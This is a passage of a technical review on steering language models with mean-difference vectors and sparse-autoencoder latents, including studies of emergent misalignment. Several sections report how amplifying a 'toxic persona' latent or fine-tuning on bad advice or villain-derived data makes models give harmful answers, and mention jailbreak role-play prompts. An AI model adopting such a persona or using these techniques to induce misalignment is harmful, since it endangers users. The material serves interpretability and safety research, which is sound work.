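| 249 | Understatement | 7 |
| 269 | Scathing reviews | 6 |
| 573 | First-person narrative | 6 |

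For comparison, fine-tuning on wrong advice about maths, science, health or cars gave scores of 56% to 71%, and fine-tuning on insecure code gave 20%. Amplifying the toxic-persona latent therefore did about as much harm as some of the training runs. The steering scores are probably a little high, because Wang and colleagues chose the latents and their strengths using the same 44 questions.

The steering step was essential because the ranking alone gave a long list of changes with little indication of which ones mattered. Nine latents increased more than the toxic persona latent, and none of them is in the table.

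Subtracting the toxic-persona direction from the misaligned models reduced their harmful answers. This almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, OpenAI reports, but not in the one trained on bad legal information. OpenAI calls steering with a single vector a "blunt instrument" because answers sometimes became incoherent or stopped abruptly when the steering was strong enough to cause misalignment. OpenAI limited incoherence but, unlike Chen and colleagues, did not report how steering affected MMLU scores.

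A further test helps explain why fine-tuning activates this latent. Amplifying it in the original GPT-4o made the model better at predicting every dataset of incorrect advice and worse at predicting almost every dataset of correct advice. A model can therefore fit bad advice better by adopting the toxic persona, even though the persona affects much more than advice. This is also consistent with the explanation for adding a persona vector during training, which is that if steering already supplies the persona, learning it in the weights improves the fit less.

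### What the activating examples revealed

The passages that most strongly activate the toxic-persona latent are largely quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI gives examples from a Nazi war criminal, a fictional villain and a misogynist. In chat data, the latent activates on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activation separated these prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUROC of 0.93.

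These examples suggested that the model had learned various characters from its original training text and that the bad advice made one of them more active. Nothing in a dataset about car repairs points to this explanation, and a researcher who started from "insecure code" or "wrong advice" would have built a vector for a different concept.

The toxic persona latent and the sarcastic latents have fairly different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.02 and 0.20. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona latent made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas the latent for sarcasm and satire did increase them. A single mean-difference vector between the models would have combined these changes, and its effect on the output would not have shown that they were separable.

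A contrastive method can separate different kinds of misalignment once someone knows what to look for. Wang and colleagues describe work by Soligo and others, who computed a general misalignment vector from the difference between misaligned and aligned answers, then used the same method to find vectors for particular kinds of misalignment. Adding the general vector made an aligned model harmful, and removing it from several misaligned models made them safer. The dictionary's advantage was that researchers could find the categories in it without choosing them beforehand, as with the unanticipated latent for internal conflict in Claude.

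The latent was also useful for detecting misalignment early. Its activation increased when as little as 5% of the training data was incorrect, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code. Models fine-tuned on human-written datasets sometimes gave harmful answers as they became incoherent, but the toxic persona latent was not very active in those models, so it does not detect every problem.

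### A contrast between models instead of prompts

Wang and colleagues trained their dictionary without labels, but they chose the latent from it by comparing average activations between different models on the same prompts. Chen and colleagues also took a difference of averages, in their case between one model's answers under different prompts, and used that difference itself as the steering vector.

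The search also required a model with the unwanted behaviour and a grader that could recognise it. To test how much the ranking depended on the evaluation questions, Wang and colleagues repeated it with prompts from the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th and the three main sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd, so a researcher checking the top 100 could have found all four. This version still requires the models before and after fine-tuning, and the steering test still requires a way to grade the behaviour.

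Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, linked the two methods more explicitly. They computed the mean difference between the raw activations of a misaligned model and those of the original, then looked for the SAE latents whose decoder directions were most similar to it. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, they found latents for evil personas, manipulation and sarcasm. Removing ten chosen latents from one layer substantially reduced misalignment in each model but did not eliminate it.

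Arditi and Chen were surprised that the Llama latents also became more active after fine-tuning on good data, though less so than after bad data. Comparing a harmfully trained model only with the original therefore mixes the effects of harmful training with those of fine-tuning in general. A better control is a second model fine-tuned on correct answers to similar questions.

The effect also depends on the training method. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen2.5 with LoRA moved its activations towards a misalignment-persona direction, while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away from it, by nearly the same amount for secure and insecure code. Wang and colleagues saw their toxic-persona latent increase after full fine-tuning of GPT-4o, so this pattern may not hold in every model.

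### The latents that became less active

In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the latent at the bottom of the same ranking, which decreased most, responds to explanatory and instructional text and is the most active latent on the token that marks the start of an assistant's answer. Amplifying it reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% incoherence.

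Many of the latents that restored good behaviour in this way caused little misalignment when the researchers subtracted them from the original model. The toxic persona latent could do both. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have weakened the model's usual helpful character as well as strengthening a harmful one. Someone using a vector for evil would have no particular reason to look for a latent about clear explanations.

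It is less certain that amplifying the helpful latent is the better remedy. Wang and colleagues chose it for how well it restored good behaviour, but chose the toxic persona latent for how well it caused misalignment. They note that this could favour the helpful latents in the comparison.

### Results on open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search on four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good answers in the same field, to control for changes due to the field itself. They then read the descriptions of the 200 latents that increased most and the 200 that decreased most in each field, and chose about 30 candidates per model.

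About a fifth of the candidates caused misalignment. The strongest, a latent in Gemma 3 27B for harmful jailbreak personas, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. This supports the result from GPT-4o, although the effect was much weaker in Llama and Qwen.

The candidates' rank by activation change did not predict how well they steered, but reading their descriptions helped identify effective ones. On the three models with a random comparison, the chosen latents produced misalignment in 2.2% to 4.6% of answers on average, compared with at most 0.2% for random picks from the same pools of strongly shifted latents. Latents that caused misalignment could not always reverse it. The ones that caused it most strongly in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to restore good behaviour across all three fields.

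Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful latents, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on instructions and answers that a language model had written from them did. Training a model on text that activates a harmful latent therefore won't necessarily make the model harmful.

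### Choosing latents by their effect on an answer

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, removed the need for a model from before the fine-tuning. They sampled 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers from one misaligned model, with both answers in a pair responding to the same prompt. For each latent, they estimated how much its direction contributed to an answer:

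attribution = −(g · d) · ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the decoder direction, a is the activation on a prompt token and ā is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient g measures how small changes in a affect the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. Attribution is high when moving along d would make the answer more likely and the activation is already further along d than average. The researchers average the attribution over the prompt's tokens, then subtract the result for the aligned answer from the result for the misaligned answer.

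More of the 100 latents with the largest difference could steer towards or away from misalignment than of the 100 with the largest change in activation. The strongest was a latent for provocative language, which raised misalignment by 53%. It was also the strongest in a separate test of whether a model endorses a user's beliefs when it shouldn't, raising undesirable answers by 40%.

Attribution requires matched good and bad answers, and so does computing a contrastive vector. Dupre la Tour and Mossing did not steer with the mean difference from their 35 pairs, although it would have been an easy and informative baseline.

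### Both methods on one model

Wang and colleagues say that the SAE helped them make progress faster than simpler methods, but they give no steering scores for those methods. Arditi and Chen compared the geometry of both kinds of direction for the same models. The closest latent they list has a cosine similarity of 0.14 with the mean difference between the models, so it accounts for about 2% of that vector's squared length. Steering with the latent could therefore have quite different effects from steering with the whole vector.

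Chen and colleagues also compared their persona vectors with SAE latents to break broad traits into narrower ones, though comparing them directly can mislead. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) made a similar comparison using a dictionary trained to capture differences between two models. The dictionary's main misalignment latent was the closest to both a toxic and a refusal persona vector, with similarities of 0.171 and 0.175. The researchers suggest that this latent combines several behaviours, because earlier work had found more specific latents with similarities approaching 0.4.

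Fine-tuning can also appear to change a model more when the change is measured in latents rather than raw activations. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), the raw activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity above 0.96, while the similarity of their latent activations fell as low as 0.557. Comparing latents may reveal changes that are hard to see in the raw activations. But a small shift can also switch a latent on or off if it is near its threshold, so the larger difference doesn't by itself mean that the model behaves very differently.

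*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* comes closest to a direct comparison. Its method removes chosen directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, and the researchers picked these directions by interpreting either principal components or SAE latents. Both choices made models trained on insecure code less misaligned, but principal components worked better on both models tested, reducing misalignment by a factor of 18 in Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and 6 in Mistral Small 24B. The comparison does not include a mean-difference vector, and a direction that is useful to remove during training may not be the best one to add afterwards.

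Blocking latents during training has a related weakness. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that misalignment could return with longer training. Blocking more latents reduced it again, which suggests that the model had begun to produce the behaviour through other directions in the same layer.

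## Contrastive vectors expressed in dictionary latents

Mean-difference vectors and the decoder directions of latents lie in the same space, so it should be possible to write the former in terms of the latter. If a mean-difference vector were a sum of a few latents, their labels would describe what it contains, and removing the irrelevant ones might improve it. A mean-difference vector is a weighted sum of latents plus whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, but the SAE's encoder returns the wrong weights when given the vector directly. Vectors that combine the two methods have steered better than either alone in most tests so far. However, some of these tests computed the mean difference from very few examples, which is where an SAE should help most.

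### Why encoding a steering vector misleads

The first attempts to decompose steering vectors had mixed results, according to *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024). In GPT-2 XL, only some of the latents that the encoder returned seemed relevant to the behaviour, and removing the others sometimes improved steering. In another study, vectors rebuilt from their latents did much worse than the originals at tasks such as translating from English to Spanish.

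To find out why, Mayne and colleagues computed a mean-difference vector for instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B from the corrigibility questions of Panickssery and colleagues. They took the vector from layer 14, where steering worked best, and encoded it with a Gemma Scope SAE of 16,384 latents. As a control, they also encoded a vector of zeros. The table shows every latent that ranked in the top five for either vector.

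| Latent | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | Outside top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |
| 15471 | Outside top five | 11.84 |

Four of the top five latents are the same and have nearly the same activations, so the list contains very little information about corrigibility. The vectors for six other behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, also had latents 4888 and 15603 at the top.

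These numbers come mostly from the constants that the encoder adds to its weighted sums. Activations from ordinary text are long vectors, so their weighted sums are large. Subtracting one average activation from another leaves a much shorter vector, whose weighted sums are small compared with the constants. For latent 4888, the corrigibility vector contributed only about 6 of the 95.

Scaling the vector to the length of an ordinary activation doesn't solve the problem. Ordinary activations contain a default part, present whatever the text, that is strongly negative along latent 4888. The SAE adds a constant of 86.20 that cancels this part, so the latent normally stays near zero. Taking a difference of means removes the default part, so nothing cancels the constant. If the corrigibility vector were ten times as long, its contribution would grow from 6 to 60, and the latent's activation would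 rise to about 149.

The encoder also never returns negative values, although a contrastive vector should have many. Of the latents that were active on either side of the corrigibility pairs, 51.2% were more active on the negative examples. Across the seven behaviours, between 44 and 58 of the 100 latents with the largest differences were more active on the negative examples. A steering vector should reduce these latents, but the encoder returns zero for them, as if they were irrelevant.

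A decrease in one latent can look like an increase in another. Latent 14004 is strongly active on the negative corrigibility examples but not on the positive ones. Latent 3517 is rarely active on either, but its cosine similarity with latent 14004 is −0.82, so the two point in roughly opposite directions. The contrastive vector points away from 14004 and therefore towards 3517, so the encoder returns a positive value for 3517.

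Either description could be right, depending on the token. Adding the vector would reduce latent 14004 where it is already active, but might activate latent 3517 where 14004 is inactive. Mayne and colleagues raise this possibility without testing it. If they are right, no single list of latents can describe what a steering vector does to every input.

An even split between positive and negative latents doesn't show that decreasing the negative ones helps to steer the model, because random differences between two sets of texts would also be negative about half the time.

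Some latents found in steering vectors are meaningful. *sae features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* reports that single "truthful" latents extracted from sycophancy vectors were most active on the correct answer to 56.1% of MMLU questions, compared with 25% for guessing. Researchers can also bypass the encoder by comparing a vector with each decoder direction, as Arditi and Chen did for misaligned models. This avoids the encoder's constants, but nearly opposite latents are still a problem.

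### Encoding first and subtracting afterwards

Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the positive and negative activations separately and then subtracting one set of latent activations from the other. The encoder then receives only ordinary activations, and the resulting differences can be negative.

As an example with invented numbers, take two latents whose directions are at right angles, and set the encoder's constants to zero. The encoder measures how far an activation extends along each direction. It returns this number if it is above a threshold of 5, and zero otherwise. (The thresholds in the SAE that Mayne and colleagues used range from 1.12 to 9.86.)

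| Latent | Negative example | Positive example | Encode the difference vector | Subtract the latent activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 0 | +2 |

The difference vector has components of −7 along A and +2 along B. Neither is above 5, so encoding the vector returns zero for both latents and loses the contrast. Subtracting the latent activations instead gives the correct values, −7 and +2.

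The threshold can still distort the result. Suppose the activation extends 4 along a third latent on the negative example and 6 on the positive one. If 4 is below the threshold, the encoder returns 0 and 6, so the subtraction gives +6 when the real change is only 2. The missing 4 is in the SAE's reconstruction error for the negative example.

The same accounting works for any SAE. Each activation equals its reconstruction plus an error, e. Averaging over the positive examples and subtracting the average over the negative ones gives

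v = Σ (f̄ᵢ⁺ − f̄ᵢ⁻) · dᵢ + (ē⁺ − ē⁻)

Here f̄ᵢ⁺ and f̄ᵢ⁻ are the average activations of latent i on the positive and negative examples, dᵢ is its decoder direction, and ē⁺ and ē⁻ are the average errors. The decoder's constant cancels, so every mean-difference vector is a weighted sum of decoder directions plus a difference between average errors, even if the SAE is bad. Mayne and colleagues list using two reconstructions as a drawback of their proposal, because it gives the SAE's errors more chances to affect the result. Errors that are the same on both sides cancel, and the rest stay in the last term.

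The equation also limits what a dictionary can add. Decoding the differences in all the latents gives the mean difference without its error term. If a vector made from latents steers much better than the mean difference, the improvement must come from leaving out the error term or some latents, reweighting the latents, or choosing a better steering strength.

### Steering with a contrast among latents

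*Steering Large Language Model Activations in Sparse Spaces*, by Bayat, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2025), introduced sparse activation steering, which uses contrastive pairs to find the latents specific to a behaviour and then strengthens or suppresses them. They report finer control over Gemma 2 models and say larger dictionaries make the steering vectors easier to interpret. Neither claim establishes that these vectors change behaviour more than a plain mean difference would.

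*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) uses the contrast among latents to control which language a model writes in. For each of 21 languages, the researchers average the latent activations over texts in that language and subtract the average over the other languages. While the model runs, they add α times this contrast to the latent activations, decode, and add the SAE's error back. Because the decoder is linear, this has the same effect as

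h → h + α · Σ (f̄ᵢ⁺ − f̄ᵢ⁻) · dᵢ

which is ordinary steering with a mean difference that lacks its error term.

In the main test, the researchers prompted the model in one language to translate an English sentence and steered its answer towards another language. They compared SAEs they trained on Wikipedia text in all 21 languages, SAEs they trained on English Wikipedia alone, and the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs. The table gives results for layer 14 of Gemma 2 9B and layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. COMET is an automatic measure of translation quality.

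| Model and SAE | Output in the intended language (%) | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 21 languages | 54.4 | 73.6 |
| Gemma, English only | 52.2 | 73.2 |
| Gemma Scope | 45.0 | 61.8 |
| Llama, 21 languages | 57.0 | 73.3 |
| Llama, English only | 60.9 | 71.6 |
| Llama Scope | 0.1 | 2.7 |

The researchers conclude that multilingual training consistently makes SAEs better at steering. But at these layers the advantage over English-only training is small, and in Llama the English-only SAE switched the language slightly more often. The experiments also don't include steering with the mean difference of the raw activations, so they can't show whether using a dictionary helped.

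The result for Llama Scope shows how a dictionary can fail to capture a concept. At every layer, its contrasts for different languages were much more similar to one another than the mean differences of the raw activations were. Much of what distinguishes one language from another was probably in the SAE's error, which a contrast among latents can't include. The very low COMET score suggests that the output had also broken down. The researchers used a strength of 5 for every Llama dictionary, which may have been too high for this one.

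In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) directly compared steering with a plain mean difference and steering with a contrast among latents, using both as baselines for their own method. They steered models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. Their positive examples were activations from successful attempts at a task, and their negative examples were from failed ones.

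For the latent version, they trained a separate SAE for each task on the same activations they used for the mean difference. They dropped latents that were active on fewer than 0.5% of these activations, and those whose average values on successes and failures differed by less than a factor of two. They decoded the differences in the remaining latents' averages into a vector, then scaled it and the mean-difference vector to length one. The table shows average success rates.

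| Model and benchmark | No steering (%) | Mean difference (%) | Latent contrast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, MetaWorld | 69 | 79 | 77 |
| π0-FAST, MetaWorld | 71 | 71 | 79 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 43 | 47 | 60 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 62 | 71 | 76 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40 | 42 | 49 |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59 | 62 | 69 |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32 | 36 | 42 |

The latent contrast did better in six of the seven rows, by 5 to 13 points. The comparison favours it slightly, because Miao and colleagues tried strengths up to 2 for the latent contrast but only up to 1 for the mean difference. The mean difference might have caught up in some tasks at higher strengths. For each task, they chose the best of four strengths and reported its score on the same 30 attempts, which inflates both methods' scores.

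The small number of examples may also help explain why the latent contrast did better here. The vectors for each task came from only about 15 attempts, sometimes with just a handful of successes. A few successes will share accidental details, such as where an object stood, and these details go into the mean difference. Dropping latents with similar averages in successful and failed attempts may remove some of them. COAST's main method, which multiplies the activation by a matrix instead of adding a vector, beat both baselines in every row when the researchers used the same matrix throughout each attempt.

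Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, try to reduce this kind of noise in language models. They find the latents that best separate positive from negative examples and scale up their activations while reconstructing each example. They then compute the mean difference or train a probe as usual, so the chosen latents have more weight in the resulting vector. They report that this raises the steering success rate by 4–16% for the two kinds of vector.

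Selected latents have also worked well for resolving conflicts between a supplied passage and what the model learned in training. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2025) reports a 10% improvement over earlier methods that edit activations. However, Liu and colleagues found that a mean-difference vector and a large set of latents performed nearly equally on a similar task.

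### Building a vector for its measured effect

All of these methods assume that adding a latent's decoder direction makes the model write text that activates the latent. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) tested this assumption in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*. They generated text with and without a steering vector, ran both sets through the unsteered model, and recorded how much each latent's average activation differed between the two. This method measures changes across whole passages, whereas Arad and colleagues' output score covers only the next token.

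One latent in Gemma 2 2B activates on the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with its decoder direction mostly produced the digits of years, much as amplifying the "primary" latent had produced "school". A latent for the word "say" similarly increased the activation of a latent for "Hello".

Their method, SAE-targeted steering (SAE-TS), works backwards from such measurements. Chalnev and colleagues measured the effects of 50,000 steering vectors, which they took from the decoder of a larger SAE. They then fitted a linear function that predicts the effects ŷ of any vector x:

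ŷ = xM + b

Column j of the matrix M, written Mⱼ, describes how the effect on latent j depends on the vector. Among vectors of length one, the one with the largest predicted effect on latent j points along Mⱼ. The steering vector is

s = Mⱼ / ‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb / ‖Mb‖

The second term subtracts a direction associated with b, the effects that the function predicts regardless of the steering vector. Some of these effects may be signs of degraded text, because steering in any direction tends to damage the output.

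The formula has no term for side effects on other latents, but the training data accounts for them indirectly. Chalnev and colleagues chose each vector's strength so that it raised the model's prediction loss by 0.5. A vector that disrupts many things at once reaches this limit at a low strength, so its measured effect on latent j is small, and the fit gives it little weight. Solving the equation for a vector that changes only latent j scored much lower, averaging 0.120 against 0.360.

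Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, combined this method with a contrast. SAE-TS targets one latent that the user has to choose, while feature-guided activation additions (FGAA) choose several from examples:

1. Average the latent activations over the desired examples and subtract the average over the undesired ones.
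2. Discard latents that are active on more than 1% of tokens, and those that respond most strongly to the marker at the start of a text.
3. Keep the few latents with the largest increases, along with the sizes of these increases.
4. Use the fitted function to find a vector that should produce these effects.

Both groups steered base versions of Gemma 2 at layer 12 towards nine targets, such as weddings, anger, London and writing in French. The model continued the words "I think" for about 32 tokens, and GPT-4o-mini rated how well the text matched the target and how coherent it was. The score is the product of these two ratings, each from 0 to 1, at the best steering strength. The table gives averages over the nine targets.

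| Method | 2B, Chalnev et al. | 9B, Chalnev et al. | 2B, Soo et al. | 9B, Soo et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single latent | 0.129 | 0.218 | 0.140 | 0.227 |
| Mean difference | 0.217 | 0.253 | 0.220 | 0.273 |
| SAE-TS | 0.360 | 0.338 | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| FGAA | – | – | 0.470 | 0.398 |

The mean difference beat single latents on both models, as it did in AxBench, and both combined methods beat the mean difference. Most of the improvement over a single latent comes from using measured effects. SAE-TS targets the same latent as the single-latent method but uses the fitted vector instead of the decoder direction, which added 0.22 on the 2B model and 0.12 on the 9B model. Choosing several latents from examples added another 0.11 and 0.05, respectively.

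The results for individual targets are less one-sided, especially on the larger model. On that model, Chalnev and colleagues found that the mean difference beat SAE-TS on four of the nine targets and tied on one. Soo and colleagues found that FGAA was best for eight targets on the 2B model but only four on the 9B model, where the mean difference was best for anger, Christianity and conspiracy theories.

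London strongly affects the averages because the mean difference almost completely failed there, scoring 0.048 on the 2B model while SAE-TS scored 0.538. Without London, SAE-TS's lead in the results of Chalnev and colleagues falls from 0.14 to 0.10 on the 2B model and from 0.08 to 0.06 on the 9B model.

The judge's scores may also have been biased towards the new methods. Coherence normally falls as steering gets stronger, but with SAE-TS it first rose, from 0.64 to about 0.71. Chalnev and colleagues traced this rise to the second term of the formula, which FGAA also uses. Steering with that term alone filled the text with proper nouns, which they suspect wrongly raised GPT-4o-mini's coherence scores. Even if the whole rise is an error, it would inflate the scores by only about a tenth, much less than SAE-TS's lead.

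FGAA had another advantage because Soo and colleagues tried keeping one to eight latents and chose the best number for each target. The mean difference has no such setting, and they computed it from small sets of unmatched texts. For love and for conspiracy theories, they used ten desired and ten undesired phrases, some as short as "I love you" and "Hate". AxBench used far more examples, so these scores probably understate how well a carefully built mean difference can perform.

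All of the methods damaged the model's general abilities at high steering strength. With every method Soo and colleagues used, the 2B model's MMLU accuracy stayed close to normal below a strength of about 50 and fell sharply between 50 and 150. FGAA's best strength for steering this model toward love was 80, which is already in the range where accuracy falls.

Measuring effects also takes a lot of compute, because it requires generating text for thousands of steering vectors at every layer. Soo and colleagues used layer 12 because it was the only layer with published measurements for these models.

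### When filtering removes noise and when it removes signal

Researchers still build steering vectors from selected latents. *Right Token, Right Time* (November 2026) selects the latents whose activations increase most from neutral text to text showing a behaviour, and combines their decoder directions into a steering vector. Its rationale is that a few latents specific to the behaviour should be less entangled with unrelated attributes than a mean difference. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes this general approach as an extension of contrastive steering and cites many recent examples.

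Whether the argument holds depends on how the concept is spread over the latents. Suppose all decoder directions are orthogonal and 1,000 latents differ by 0.1 between the two sets of texts by chance. Together they add a component of length √(1000 × 0.1²) = 3.2 to the mean difference. If the concept consists of three latents that differ by 1 each, its component has length √3 = 1.7, and the cosine similarity between the mean difference and the concept is only 0.48. Keeping only the three largest differences removes the noise and raises the similarity to 1.

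If the concept instead consists of 300 latents that differ by 0.1 each, its component still has length 1.7, so the similarity before filtering is again 0.48. But no three latents stand out, and even if the filter happened to keep three that belong to the concept, it would remove nearly all the signal and the similarity would fall to 0.1.

Using more examples averages out accidental differences, which reduces the need for a filter, but it doesn't remove systematic ones, such as the gap in style between GPT-4o-mini and Gemma in AxBench. A filter could remove such a difference only if the latents for style are separate from those for the concept and a person or an automated method can tell them apart.

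The filters in FGAA show how difficult this is. In Soo and colleagues' list of the latents that increase most for praise, the top one is labelled as sentence starters and transitional phrases. A latent for mathematical notation comes fifth, ahead of one for good wishes. For conspiracy theories, a latent for the word "the" also passed the filters. If the labels are right, ranking latents by the size of their increase keeps some that reflect accidents of a small dataset.

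Decreases are even harder to interpret. FGAA discards all of them because including them often made steering worse. For conspiracy theories, one of the undesired phrases mentioned the weather forecast, and a weather latent was among the largest decreases. Suppressing that latent would not help steer the model towards conspiracy theories. But the same list contains a latent for evidence-based research, which FGAA also discards even though it could well be part of the contrast. With closely matched pairs, such as the corrigibility questions, more of the decreases may reflect the behaviour, and discarding them could remove much of the signal.

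A filter cannot keep a concept that the dictionary lacks. Chalnev and colleagues found no latent specific to London in their SAE for Gemma 2 9B, so they combined latents for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom. SAE-TS scored 0.314 with this mixture, compared with 0.538 on the smaller model, whose dictionary had a suitable latent. If an SAE reconstructs a concept as badly as Llama Scope seems to reconstruct language, the error term may hold most of what the user wants, so the plain mean difference is the safer choice.

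One can test whether the filter has removed signal by subtracting the filtered vector from the mean difference and steering with the remainder. If the remainder still produces the behaviour, the filter has removed signal.
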